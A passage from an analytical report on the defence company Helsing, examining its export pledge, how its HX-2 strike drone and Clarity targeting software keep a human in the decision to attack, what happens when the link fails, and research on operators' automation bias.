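The Eurofighter is a joint product of Germany, Britain, Italy and Spain, and its export customers include Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar. In October 2025 Turkey ordered 20 from Britain, after Germany dropped its objections. If those aircraft contained Helsing's software, it would go to a country that fails every test in the table above.

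There is no public evidence that exported Eurofighters carry Helsing's AI. Helsing's contribution to the aircraft is AI for electronic warfare, which involves detecting and countering enemy radar. In promotional text on the site of the events company Defence IQ, Helsing refers to "the German Eurofighter". Germany is adapting some of its Eurofighters for this role, and the equipment is not standard on the export model.

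The Gripen E fits the pledge less clearly. Saab, which makes the aircraft, owns shares in Helsing, and Contrary Research reports that the two companies aim to integrate Helsing's software into it to improve its electronic warfare and surveillance. Brazil already flies the Gripen E, and Thailand and Colombia ordered it in 2025. Thailand scored 6.27 on the EIU index for 2024, which would satisfy McKinsey's rule, but Freedom House downgraded it to Not Free for the same year after a court dissolved the largest opposition party.

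No public evidence shows that any exported Gripen carries Helsing's software. That is only mildly reassuring, because manufacturers seldom disclose what software runs in an electronic warfare system, and customers have good reasons to keep it secret. Helsing could settle the matter by stating whether its contracts with Saab and Airbus require its consent before the software goes to a new country.

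The law covers some of this. Germany can attach conditions when it licenses the transfer of software to Sweden, and its long opposition to the Turkish order shows that it can delay a partner's sale. But governments often relax such controls to make joint projects workable. Under a 2019 agreement, Germany generally does not object when France exports a weapon system whose German parts make up less than 20% of its value. This threshold works less well for software than for parts such as gearboxes, because software may account for little of an aircraft's price and still determine how well it fights.

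### Resale and capture

Helsing's published pledge covers only the first sale, and a democratic customer may later sell its weapons to someone else. Turkey, for example, has sought used Eurofighters from Qatar and Oman. Germany usually makes buyers of weapons of war promise not to pass them on without its consent, and it sometimes sends inspectors to check. Official resale of strike drones is fairly unlikely because armies use them up quickly, but small drones are easy to steal and smuggle.

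Capture is harder to prevent, and a pledge or licence can do little about it. Some drones fail to explode, and jamming brings others down. The HX-2 carries a computer with stored maps and image-recognition software, according to Contrary Research, and Russian forces could recover that computer from a drone that lands intact behind their lines. Encryption may protect the code for a while, but an enemy could still study the hardware, test how the drone responds to decoys and jamming, and copy anything useful.

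Selling only to democracies cannot guarantee that only democracies end up with the technology, because any weapon used in a war can fall into enemy hands. It would be unreasonable to call such a loss a breach of the pledge, but a company that takes the risk seriously would design its drones on the assumption that an enemy will eventually open one.

### When a democracy breaks the law

The pledge depends on a customer's form of government, but a country can score well on elections and still have an army that does not spare civilians. Helsing seems to have recognised this, since Contrary Research's account of the early screen lists a country's moral standards in war among the things the index failed to capture.

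Israel illustrates the problem. The EIU gave it 7.80 for 2024, slightly less than France, but its conduct of the war in Gaza led to accusations of genocide, which it denies. In Recall's summary of the podcast, Reil uses Israel as an example of how quickly opinion about right and wrong can shift during a conflict. He also argues that defence companies should consider more than static export laws. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether Helsing would sell to Israel. No evidence has emerged that it does.

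On paper, the law is better suited to such a case than the pledge, because it covers how the weapon is used. EU rules oblige governments to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the arms for serious violations of the law of war, even if no one has traced a particular weapon to a particular crime.

How governments apply that standard can be disputed. Germany licensed about €1.47 billion in arms exports to Israel between October 2023 and June 2026, according to *Arming International Crimes* (2026) by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation that campaigns against these exports. ECCHR argues that the risk had long since passed the legal threshold. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order emergency measures against Germany, but it did not decide whether the exports were lawful. The German government briefly restricted new licences in August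 2025 but never stopped all exports.

That dispute shows that a government makes a political judgement when it grants a licence, and it may have other reasons to support the buyer. A company with its own rule on unlawful use could stop supplying the buyer before the government withdraws the licence, for example by suspending deliveries when an international court or a United Nations inquiry finds serious violations involving the type of weapon it supplies. Helsing's public commitments include no such rule, so the company appears to rely on the same government that licenses other arms companies when an independent ethical judgement would be most useful.

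### What the pledge adds to the law

The pledge can only narrow what the law allows. Helsing can turn down a customer that the German government would approve, but it cannot supply one that the government has rejected, at least not from Germany. Drones built in another country would also come under that country's export law, which may be looser or stricter than Germany's.

The pledge therefore mainly affects sales to friendly autocracies. A German arms company may sell to Saudi Arabia or the Emirates with a licence, but Helsing has implied that it will not. Outsiders could check this more easily than anything else in the company's ethics statement, because a single confirmed sale to Saudi Arabia would show that Helsing had broken its word. No such sale is publicly known, which counts in the company's favour.

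Keeping the pledge has probably cost Helsing little revenue so far, because it has enough demand at home to do without the Gulf. The €448 million in German sales to the Gulf covers the whole industry, and it is roughly a tenth of the maximum value of the framework agreement that Helsing and its competitor Stark have with the German government.

That may change with Contra, Helsing's new air-defence system. It is meant to destroy Geran drones, a family that began as a Russian version of an Iranian design. The Gulf states are within range of Iran and have the money to buy protection. Selling them interceptors would be much easier to justify than selling them strike drones, since an interceptor over Abu Dhabi mainly protects the people below it. But the Emirates are not a democracy, and Helsing's pledge makes no exception for defensive weapons.

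## How the HX-2 strikes a target and where a person decides

Helsing says that a person makes the critical decisions when its drones attack, whoever the customer is. The HX-2 is the best product for testing this claim because Helsing designs and builds the whole aircraft and Ukrainian and German soldiers have flown it.

The HX-2 has a range of about 100 kilometres and uses the same software as the HF-1, a simpler drone that Helsing developed with a Ukrainian partner. By July 2025 Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s, and Ukrainian units had used several hundred of them, according to a hartpunkt article that Calibre Defence published in English as *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Helsing keeps revising the software based on those units' experience. Because the drones share software, Helsing's statements about the HF-1 are also evidence about the HX-2, at least for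 functions that both have.

### From target report to impact

Most public descriptions of an HX-2 mission come from Helsing's managers and from soldiers who fly the drone, and they agree on the main steps. The example target is again the tank at the edge of the wood, 40 kilometres behind the front.

The mission starts with a target report. A reconnaissance drone films a tank, and the HX-2 receives the tank's coordinates and a short description, such as "main battle tank in position". Helsing's co-founder Niklas Köhler explained this at a press briefing, according to a hartpunkt article that UAS Vision reposted as *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. If the reconnaissance crew has studied the pictures, a person has already judged that they show a tank worth attacking. If the link to the reconnaissance drone fails, the report arrives late or not at all, and the coordinates are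 useless once the tank has driven off.

An operator then assigns the target to a drone. Helsing's Altra software merges live data from drones and human spotters into one picture and suggests which weapon to use against which target, as the company's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* describes. It also drafts the plan of attack for a group of drones, according to Rozouvan (2025), in *DSEI 2025*. The operator accepts or changes the suggestion, uploads the mission and gives the order to launch. If new pictures stop arriving before launch, the operator must wait or launch on old information.

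During the flight, the HX-2 works out its position by matching hundreds of terrain features from a downward-facing camera with a digital map stored on board. It therefore does not need satellite navigation, which is easy to jam. The operator mostly just watches and, if necessary, redirects the drone. Losing the radio link at this stage barely affects the flying, but the operator can no longer redirect the drone or learn what it detects. Bad weather may be a bigger problem for navigation. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a Ukrainian crew having to abort a flight after the sky clouded over.

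Near the wood, automatic target recognition takes over the search, using context as well as the camera image. When the system finds something that fits the report, the operator looks at the image and confirms it as the target to attack. In Köhler's account, the earlier launch order only sends the drone to look, and this confirmation is the engagement decision.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Black told DW that the HX-2 can identify targets by itself but cannot tell whether one is already destroyed. Without a person to confirm the strike, the drone might be wasted on a wreck. Recognising a wreck is one of the easier judgements, since a burnt-out tank usually looks different from an intact one. It is harder to tell from a picture that a crew is trying to surrender.

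After the confirmation, the drone attacks by itself. It dives at up to 220 kilometres per hour, and terminal guidance keeps it pointed at the tank even if the tank moves or the link fails. Köhler considers the last three seconds decisive, because the software must correct for the wind, the drone's own speed and the target's movement within milliseconds. At full speed, the drone covers about 180 metres in those three seconds. While the link holds, the operator can watch and may be able to abort the dive, but nobody could usefully intervene in the last seconds.

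In its work on this final phase, Helsing used up an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, according to Köhler. It fed the results into a simulator because calibrating the system takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. Such testing shows whether the drone hits the object it is aiming at, but not whether somebody should have approved that object as a target.

A mission can also begin without a reported target. Black said his crew normally flies to a target that reconnaissance pilots have pointed out, but that the HX-2 can also pick one out itself. The Bundeswehr's *Heer testet in Litauen Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) describes something similar, where the drone flies to an area, circles there and shows targets to the operator. The steps after that are the same, but nobody has looked at the target beforehand, so the operator's confirmation is the only human check.

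### One weapon, several labels

Helsing and the trade press have described human control of the HX-2 in at least five ways, which differ in what the machine must do.

When Helsing unveiled the HX-2 on 2 December 2024, co-founder Gundbert Scherf promised autonomy with "full human control and oversight" in the press release (Helsing, 2024). Taken literally, this would require a working link to the drone until the moment of impact. The HX-2's main selling point is that it does not need one, so Scherf can only have meant control up to some earlier point, which he did not specify.

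In the same month, Helsing used different wording on its website, saying that a person must be "in or on the loop for all critical decisions". The War Zone quoted this principle in its report on the drone. The word "or" makes the principle much weaker than it sounds, because a drone that always attacked without approval would satisfy it as long as an operator could call the drone off.

In July 2025 hartpunkt reported that leaving the decision to attack with a person matched both Helsing's own commitment and the demand of Western armed forces for a "human-in-the-loop". After Köhler's later briefing, the same outlet wrote that Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an "operator on the loop", which is a less strict term. But according to that article, the operator confirms the target before the drone attacks, which puts a human in the loop. Köhler or the reporter probably meant that the operator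 supervises the drone instead of steering it.

The strict term returned in 2026, when Helsing's representatives emphasised human-in-the-loop control at a trade fair in Nuremberg, according to Barone's *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (2026). In May, Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time* (2026) described the operator as "in the loop for all strike decisions".

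| Label | Source and date | What the drone must do before attacking | What it must do if the link fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Full human control and oversight" ("complete human control and supervision") | Scherf, December 2024; heise online's report of the launch | Remain under an operator's control until impact | Break off |
| "In or on the loop for all critical decisions" | Helsing's website, December 2024 | Wait for approval, or give the operator a chance to stop it | Break off |
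| "Human-in-the-loop" | hartpunkt, July 2025 | Wait for approval | Break off |
| "Operator on the loop" | hartpunkt on Köhler's briefing, after July 2025 | Give the operator a chance to stop it | Break off |
| "In the loop for all strike decisions" | Navy Leaders, May 2026 | Wait for approval | Break off |

The last column assumes that nobody has approved the target yet. All the labels then lead to the same result, because an operator without a link can neither approve an attack nor stop one. If the HX-2 attacked anyway, that would contradict every statement Helsing has made about human control, even the weakest.

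The two labels differ most while the link between the operator and the drone works. An army that bought the drone as "human-in-the-loop" would expect it to wait for the operator's decision, however long that took. If the drone were described as "in or on the loop" instead, the army could receive one that attacks after a ten-second countdown and would have no grounds for complaint. Helsing's website contained the looser wording, while the stricter wording has reached the public mainly through journalists.

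### When the link fails

What the HX-2 may do without a link depends on what a person approved beforehand. There are three possibilities, and some have much more public evidence than others.

If the link fails after the operator has seen the picture and approved a particular tank, terminal guidance completes the attack. The evidence for this is good, although it all comes from the manufacturer and its users, who have no obvious reason to invent it. Hartpunkt lists terminal guidance as one of the drone's three AI functions, alongside navigation without satellites and automatic target recognition. Simon Brünjes, then Helsing's vice-president of sales, described the same ability in the HF-1 in July 2025. Odessa Journal and European Pravda's *German company has delivered nearly 2,000 AI-guided kamikaze drones to Ukraine* (2025) both reported his remark that once that drone locks onto a target,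 it stays locked whatever the enemy does to the radio spectrum. Black also describes the HX-2 flying on autonomously after he confirms the target.

An operator might approve a class of target in an area, such as any tank within a certain square, and the link might fail before the drone finds one. If the drone continues and attacks, software has chosen the target. Helsing comes close to describing this in product information quoted by Kyiv Post, where it claims the HX-2 can "search for, re-identify, and engage targets, even without a signal". In *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*, the Janes reporter Rozouvan took the company's claims about jamming to mean that the drone could still search for, identify and engage targets if it lost its connection to the operator.

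There are reasons to doubt that reading. According to the end of the sentence in the product information, the operator stays in or on the loop, which is impossible if the drone searches and attacks with no link. "Re-identify" also suggests that somebody has already identified the target. In Köhler's account, the operator gives confirmation after the target is found and before it is attacked. The HX-2 clearly has all the parts it would need to attack a class of targets without a link, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it this way.

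In the last case, the link fails while a drone is circling an area to look for targets, before the operator has chosen one or approved an attack. No source suggests that the HX-2 would attack, but Helsing has not published what it would do instead. It could fly home, wait for the link to return, or come down in an empty field when the battery runs low. Each option has drawbacks for the army that owns the drone, which is one reason to want a written rule.

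An ordinary mission can fall between the first two cases. For example, an operator might launch an HX-2 at the tank by the wood and lose the link to jamming after 20 minutes. The drone then finds a tank near the reported position, but the operator can't confirm the target. Helsing could argue that a person approved this tank at launch and that the drone has merely found it again. This may well be what the product information means by "re-identify".

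The argument holds only if the drone can tell that the tank it finds is the one the operator approved. The description in Köhler's example, "main battle tank in position", would fit any tank that stopped there. Classifying a vehicle as a tank is much easier than distinguishing it from another tank of the same model, especially from a different angle half an hour later. If the software only checks the class, the operator has in effect approved any tank near those coordinates. Hitting a different enemy tank might not matter much, since it would usually be a lawful target too. But if the first tank had left and the drone's own side had captured the position, the drone could hit a friendly tank.

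Köhler's sequence would avoid the problem, because the drone would have to break off its attack without a confirmation. That would make it less useful under heavy jamming, which customers are paying for it to withstand. Helsing's product information describes the HX-2 as "immune" to electronic warfare, but a drone that breaks off whenever it loses contact before the final approach would not be immune. Black's experience also contradicts that description. He told DW that the HX-2 is vulnerable to jamming, like most drones. Helsing has to give up some of the promised immunity or some of the promised control, and it has not said publicly which.

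### How long nobody is watching

Even in the best-documented case, when a person has approved the particular tank, the drone flies without supervision for some time. At 220 kilometres per hour, the HX-2 covers about 61 metres per second. It would therefore take about 49 seconds to reach the target if the link failed 3 kilometres away, and about 164 seconds if it failed 10 kilometres away.

These figures are minimums, because hartpunkt gives 220 kilometres per hour as the maximum speed during the final approach. At the cruising speed of 80 to 90 kilometres per hour that Ukrinform reported, the drone would take at least two minutes to cover 3 kilometres and about seven minutes to cover 10. An actual attack would probably take longer than the minimum but less time than at cruising speed, because the drone would approach fairly slowly and then dive fast. From 10 kilometres away, the HX-2's own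 camera might not show the operator enough to approve the tank as a target, though a reconnaissance drone circling over the wood could.

If the link fails 49 seconds before impact, a tank crew has time to climb out and surrender. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 680 metres in that time, so one that was outside the camera's view when the link failed could be next to the tank at impact. In 164 seconds, the bus would cover nearly 2.3 kilometres.

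Gunners accept a similar delay, since a shell fired at a target 20 or 30 kilometres away flies for roughly a minute or a minute and a half. By that measure, a drone that loses its link in the last 3 kilometres of a fast approach is comparable to a shell. The comparison is much harder to defend if the drone flies on for seven minutes without a link.

Unlike a shell, the HX-2 follows its target. If a tank leaves a wood while a shell is in the air, the shell still lands near the wood. If an HX-2 is locked onto the tank, the drone turns after it and may hit it in a village that the operator never looked at. Terminal guidance makes the drone more likely to hit the right vehicle but makes the place of impact less certain. The operator approves a strike on the tank but can know little about what will be around it a minute later.

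Köhler has described possible improvements that would lengthen the delay. A tank crew that notices the drone can set off smoke grenades to hide the tank, which usually makes the present HX-2 miss. A later version could recognise the smoke, turn away and attack again when the air clears. Helsing also wants the software to choose the angle of approach so that the drone hits the tank's weakest point. The operator would still decide whether to attack if the software chose the angle. But if the link failed before a second attack, the drone would have to find the tank again without the operator, relying on approval given before the first attack.

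An operator's approval could expire. For example, Helsing could program the drone to abort the strike if more than 60 seconds have passed since the operator last saw the target, or if the target has moved more than 200 metres from where the operator approved it. These limits would prevent some strikes that would have succeeded, and an army might reasonably want looser ones in open country than near a town. It is not known whether the HX-2 has such limits.

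### What keeps the decision with a person

Like Brünjes, Hartpunkt described the limit as a choice. It reported in July 2025 that letting the AI make the engagement decision would be "entirely feasible" technically, but that Helsing leaves the decision to people for ethical reasons. This is to Helsing's credit, since a company with something to hide would more likely have called the step impossible. It also means that the limit could disappear without any technical breakthrough.

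A limit of this kind can be in the hardware, the software or soldiers' orders. A hardware limit would be the most durable. The drone could carry a separate chip that blocks the final dive until it receives a coded approval from the ground station, and that the flight software cannot override. The chip would not interfere with terminal guidance, because the approval would arrive before the link failed. Helsing has not announced anything like it, and hartpunkt's account suggests that nothing in the hardware prevents a strike without such approval.

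The limit is more likely to be in the software. Barone reports that Helsing's training simulator for HX-2 operators offers several autonomy modes, from heavily assisted to more manual, and that operators can move between them as they gain confidence. The company says that engagement authority stays with the operator. But Barone does not specify which steps the most automated mode leaves out, and the simulator may not match the drone exactly. An operator under pressure can't skip confirmation if the software requires it in every mode, but if it is a setting, someone with the right access can turn it off.

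Customers also appear to decide how much of the software to use. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Brünjes told reporters in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. By the following summer, a Ukrainian pilot had told DW that the AI selects a target and he confirms it. Either Ukraine had changed its mind, or Brünjes had meant only that Ukraine would not let the software act on its own findings. In either case, the drone already had the function, and Ukraine chose whether and how to use it.

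Several parties could therefore change the requirement that a person approve each attack. Helsing could change it with a software update, and since the HX-2 and HF-1 share their software, it might not need to develop the change twice. An army could order the change if Helsing has given it access to the relevant settings. A defence ministry could write the change into a contract. Helsing promises its customers sovereign control over their weapons, and a customer that relies on this promise may well want to control the setting itself. Helsing could then guarantee only that it had delivered the drone with the requirement switched on, not that a person approves each attack.

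According to hartpunkt, Western armed forces demand a human in the loop anyway, so Helsing has given up little by leaving the decision to strike with people. The commitment would be harder to keep if a large customer asked for weapons that strike without a human decision, and Brünjes has already made an exception for a full-scale war.

### The exercise in Lithuania

Germany's new Panzerbrigade 45 gave the most recent public demonstration of the whole sequence in November 2026 at Rūdninkai, Lithuania, about 20 kilometres from the Belarusian border. It tested the HX-2 alongside the Virtus, a strike drone from Helsing's competitor Stark. Both drones had passed live-fire trials earlier that month, and the procurement office planned the first deliveries before the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*).

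The tests were part of Freedom Shield, a ten-day exercise that began on 17 November with about 3,800 soldiers from eight NATO countries, according to *Brigade 45 „Litauen“ testet Loitering Munition* (Linnemann, 2026). The brigade had about 700 drones, including around 100 strike drones from the two companies. Its commander, Christoph Huber, told visitors that the old kind of tank duel was over and that first contact is now always unmanned.

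On Sunday, 22 November, the head of the army, Christian Freuding, flew in members of the Bundestag's defence and budget committees to watch a test of strike drones. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026) gives the best account in *Bundeswehr testet taktischen Einsatz von Kamikaze-Drohnen an der NATO-Nordostflanke*. Falke reconnaissance drones, made by the German company Quantum Systems, supplied the target data. Software, including Helsing's new platform Clarity, helped to find and assign the targets. German troops had first tried Clarity at Rūdninkai days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026). The strike drones, which carried plaster instead of explosives, took off in sleet, circled for a while out of the visitors' sight and hearing, and then dived onto tanks and infantry fighting vehicles.

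In earlier tests, the manufacturers' employees had controlled the drones. At Rūdninkai, soldiers who had trained on the systems for about a year were in charge of them and responsible for their tactical use. This matters for Helsing's commitment because the person in the loop is now a soldier under orders, and the company's ethics workshops do not extend to soldiers.

The politicians could watch the launch and the dive through binoculars, but the decision to engage happens on a screen. From the ground, a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that picks its own tank. The setting was also as easy as possible for both the software and the operators, since every vehicle on the range was a legitimate target and there were no civilians to mistake for soldiers. A successful dive in those conditions is good evidence that the HX-2 can hit a tank, but it shows much less about whether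 a person or the software chose the target.

Wiegold reports that a person is supposed to keep final control, but he leaves open whether this would hold if the link were disrupted in combat. Monroy (2026), in *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law*, also considers it unclear how far the drones act autonomously. He describes a case that a member of the opposition Left Party had put to the Bundestag's research service. In it, a soldier programs a target into a strike drone, which circles for hours and then dives onto a tank because the tank's shape or heat matches a stored pattern. That is an attack on a class of targets, and whether the law allows it is a separate question from whether the HX-2 can carry it out.

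The German army could have tested at Rūdninkai what an HX-2 does when its link fails. Linnemann notes that electronic warfare was a larger part of this exercise than before, and the range had everything needed for a simple test. Soldiers could have launched an HX-2 at a reported tank, jammed the link before anyone confirmed the target, and recorded whether the drone attacked, waited or turned away. Neither Wiegold nor The Straits Times mentions such a test. The army may have done one without publishing the result, and it has some reason to keep the details from Russia. But Freuding told his visitors that the army would use these drones if a war started that night, so someone in the army ought to know already what they do when the link fails.

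## How well an operator can check the AI's recommendations

A person who must approve each strike is a safeguard only if she notices bad recommendations and rejects them. Helsing admits in its ethics statement that whether she does depends on how much else she has to think about, how reliable the AI seems, how tired she is and how the screen presents the information. Any of these can lead her to approve a strike without really checking the recommendation.

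An operator who is following three drones, a map and a radio has little attention left for another picture. Confirming that the software has found a tank takes one click, while questioning it means opening a second picture or calling the reconnaissance crew, so a busy operator will tend to confirm. After the software has been right about 200 tanks, a close look at the next one starts to feel like a waste of time, even though the operator is there to catch the rare mistake. Operators are even more tempted to confirm without checking at the end of a night shift.

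The screen's design can affect how well an operator checks the AI's recommendations. A red box marked "tank" above a large confirm button suggests the answer before the operator has looked at the picture. Showing her the unmarked picture first and prompting her to say what she sees takes a few seconds longer, but makes her form her own view.

### What Altra and Clarity show the operator

Altra, the older of Helsing's two targeting products, works from drone pictures and spotters' reports. The operator sees the targets on a ground station or a handheld device, with a suggested weapon for each. Altra also calculates aim corrections when artillery fires. Helsing advertises that the suggestions "reduce load on the operator", which addresses one of the four problems in its ethics statement.

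Clarity, which Helsing presented in Berlin on 11 November 2026, draws on much more material. Hartpunkt calls it an agent-based platform. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself, and Clarity runs hundreds of them at once. *Helsing Clarity aims to 'connect what is seen to what is struck'* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the inputs as sensor feeds, open sources, written reports and the systems a unit already uses. The agents pick out possible targets from these inputs.

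Helsing says the operator reviews the evidence, selects each object to engage and authorises every transfer to a weapon. The Ukrainian trade outlet Kompyuternoye Obozreniye adds that the operator sees the full chain of evidence behind each conclusion. According to Stanciuc, the software must have matching evidence from separate sources and high confidence before it proposes a target, and the operator must also confirm the target. The review, as these sources describe it, is more demanding than any Helsing has described for Altra.

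How far an operator can rely on agreement between sources depends on what counts as independent. Two drones that film the same inflatable tank can both mistake it for a real one. A written report based on the first drone's pictures may look like a third source but adds no new evidence. Clarity's agents also share one evidence base, so a mistake by one could cause errors in the others. Helsing has not explained how the software guards against this.

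Someone also has to decide how confident the system must be before it recommends a target. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and early reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that those reports are probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If a Clarity customer can lower the threshold, the software could propose far more targets, and more of them would be mistakes.

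Most of what the public knows about Clarity's review step comes from Helsing. *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Reuters described the software as organising information for operators to review, but that Helsing did not disclose whether any armed forces were using it or when it might enter service. The Financial Times reported that the technology had been tested in Ukraine. *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (Stenlund, 2026) relays from the same report that Germany is likely to give Helsing and three or four other European companies initial trial contracts. Helsing has not published how often operators reject a proposal.

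Helsing says that Clarity can detect whether people are present at a location, although the company does not intend the software to be used to track individuals in order to kill them. This ability could make the operator's review much better if she received a warning about bystanders near a target, but it is unclear whether she does.

### A name on every decision

Clarity records each decision with the name of the person who made it, so investigators could find out who approved a mistaken strike. In *Clarity*, Linnemann (2026) asks how much of the responsibility would then stay with the operator, and expects the burden on her to grow as the AI proposes more.

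There is already a case of this kind involving Maven, the targeting software made by Helsing's American competitor Palantir. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Iran and killed many people. Stenlund writes that reports have linked Maven to the strike's targeting process, and that Palantir blamed human error instead of AI. Palantir may be right, but when a person has to approve the software's proposals, a manufacturer can describe every mistaken strike as a human error. It would be unfair to blame an operator for a mistake she could not have found in the time she had.

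The record may also change how operators behave. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, so an operator whose name is on the record might reject doubtful targets more readily. But she might worry about having to explain why she overruled a system that is usually right, particularly if a tank she spared later killed soldiers on her own side. A useful record would include what the operator saw and how long she had to decide, as well as her name.

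### Thirty seconds for each target

Helsing's managers have given two accounts of what the time saved by AI is for. Scherf has claimed that Altra gives operators "more time to make decisions", according to Contrary Research. At an event in September 2025, he said the aim of combining Altra with another company's command software was "less operators and more drones", Rozouvan reported. A Helsing product director said at the same event that missions could be ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews the pictures afterwards. Barone notes that such gains are hard to verify from public information.

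Both accounts can be partly true, but a saved minute spent on an additional target can't also be spent looking more carefully at the first. Armies have strong reasons to prefer the additional target. The head of the British Army praised ASGARD, a targeting project that involves Helsing, because it "exponentially reduces the time to see, decide, and strike", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*. Such systems can also save staff. With Maven, an American corps needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, as Kahn and colleagues report.

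An operator who receives ten target proposals in five minutes has 30 seconds for each. She might need 5 seconds to find the target on the map and read the label, 10 to study the picture and another 10 to compare it with a second source. That leaves 5 seconds to check for friendly troops and civilians, decide whether to attack and authorise the transfer to a weapon.

Thirty seconds is also only an average. If one doubtful vehicle takes two minutes, the other nine proposals get 20 seconds each. The operator will save time on the proposals that look straightforward, which will include any mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

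A column of tanks on an open road may take less than 30 seconds to check, while a single vehicle in a village may take much longer. An operator who received only one proposal in the same five minutes could watch the vehicle, call the reconnaissance crew and get a second opinion from a colleague. The number of proposals per operator therefore matters at least as much as the wording of the confirmation screen. NextGen Defense reports that a single operator can control a swarm of HX-2s, so the number could be high. Helsing could limit how many proposals one person may have open at a time, but an army under attack would probably want to be able to lift that limit.

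A second check later in the mission could make up for a hurried first one. If an HX-2 flies to a target from Clarity, its operator still has to confirm the picture from the drone's camera. This helps if she judges the picture afresh, but much less if she assumes that headquarters has already checked the target while headquarters assumes that she will. Calibre Defence's *Haraka Storm* describes how the work was divided in a British exercise in Kenya. A ground robot found a mock armoured vehicle and passed on its coordinates, and the exercise headquarters then attacked it with an HX-2.

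### The pauses Reil described

In 2023 Torsten Reil said that Helsing's software would include pauses for operators to consider whether they really want to follow the AI's recommendation, so that they don't approve it automatically. This is reasonable, because an interruption can break the habit of clicking through one proposal after another.

Its weakness is that people learn to click through a question they see often, as they do with cookie banners, and this one gives the operator no new information about the target. Ten five-second pauses would also use up 50 of the operator's 300 seconds, leaving her 25 seconds per target.

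A pause would probably work better if it required the operator to do something. The software could require her to name the vehicle before it shows its own label, or to open a second picture before the confirm button works. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Clarity's chain of evidence could therefore help an operator who has time to follow it, but might only reassure one who doesn't.

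The pauses do not appear in descriptions of Helsing's current products. Helsing does not mention them on its page about Altra, where it emphasises speed and a lighter workload. The published accounts of Clarity include several confirmations but no pauses, and an operator can confirm a proposal the moment it appears. The pauses may still exist, since a sales page would not necessarily list them, but Helsing has published no test of whether they make operators catch more mistakes.

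Among known products, the training simulator for the HX-2 comes closest to a remedy. Barone writes that it prepares operators to make decisions under pressure and teaches them the system's limitations. It can simulate jamming and bad weather, and it includes tools for reviewing an exercise. An instructor could use such a simulator to insert wrong recommendations and discuss with the operators why they accepted them, but Barone does not mention anyone doing this.

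### What experiments have found

Until recently, most experiments on automation bias were small, and few concerned military decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy.

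After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the features were hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They did so more often when the task was harder, when they trusted AI more and when the adviser was said to be well tested. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most background. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust the software more than they should.

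Some of the advice was correct, so a changed answer was not always a mistake. Even with no time limit, the participants got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 50%. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to advice. The study is therefore better evidence of how strongly advice influences people than of how often it misleads someone who knows the job.

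Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to real operators. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 participants of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the paper's summary statistics, the cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the civilians 23%. In another comparison in the paper, the rates are 6.5% and 11.6%. By either measure, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the civilians.

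The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for Helsing, because its customers train their operators and can tell them how well the software performs.

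But the cadets may have relied less on advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, rather than because of training in the use of AI. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%. The paper does not establish the cause. Its cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those the researchers contacted, and none had yet served as an officer.

Research outside the military gives another reason for cautious optimism. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on automation bias and found that many of those that detected it had used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs, and four studies with such experts found none. Drone operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so they may well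 check recommendations more carefully than the online workers did.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In 2003, by contrast, faulty automated identification by the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. A good review step has to prevent both mistakes, and making operators more suspicious would prevent only one.

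### What carries over to a drone operator

The aircraft task resembles an HX-2 operator's work in that both involve a quick look at a partly hidden machine, a recommendation from software and a choice that would have serious consequences outside an experiment. It is therefore plausible that hard-to-read pictures would make drone operators rely more on the AI, and that practice in recognising vehicles would make them rely on it less.

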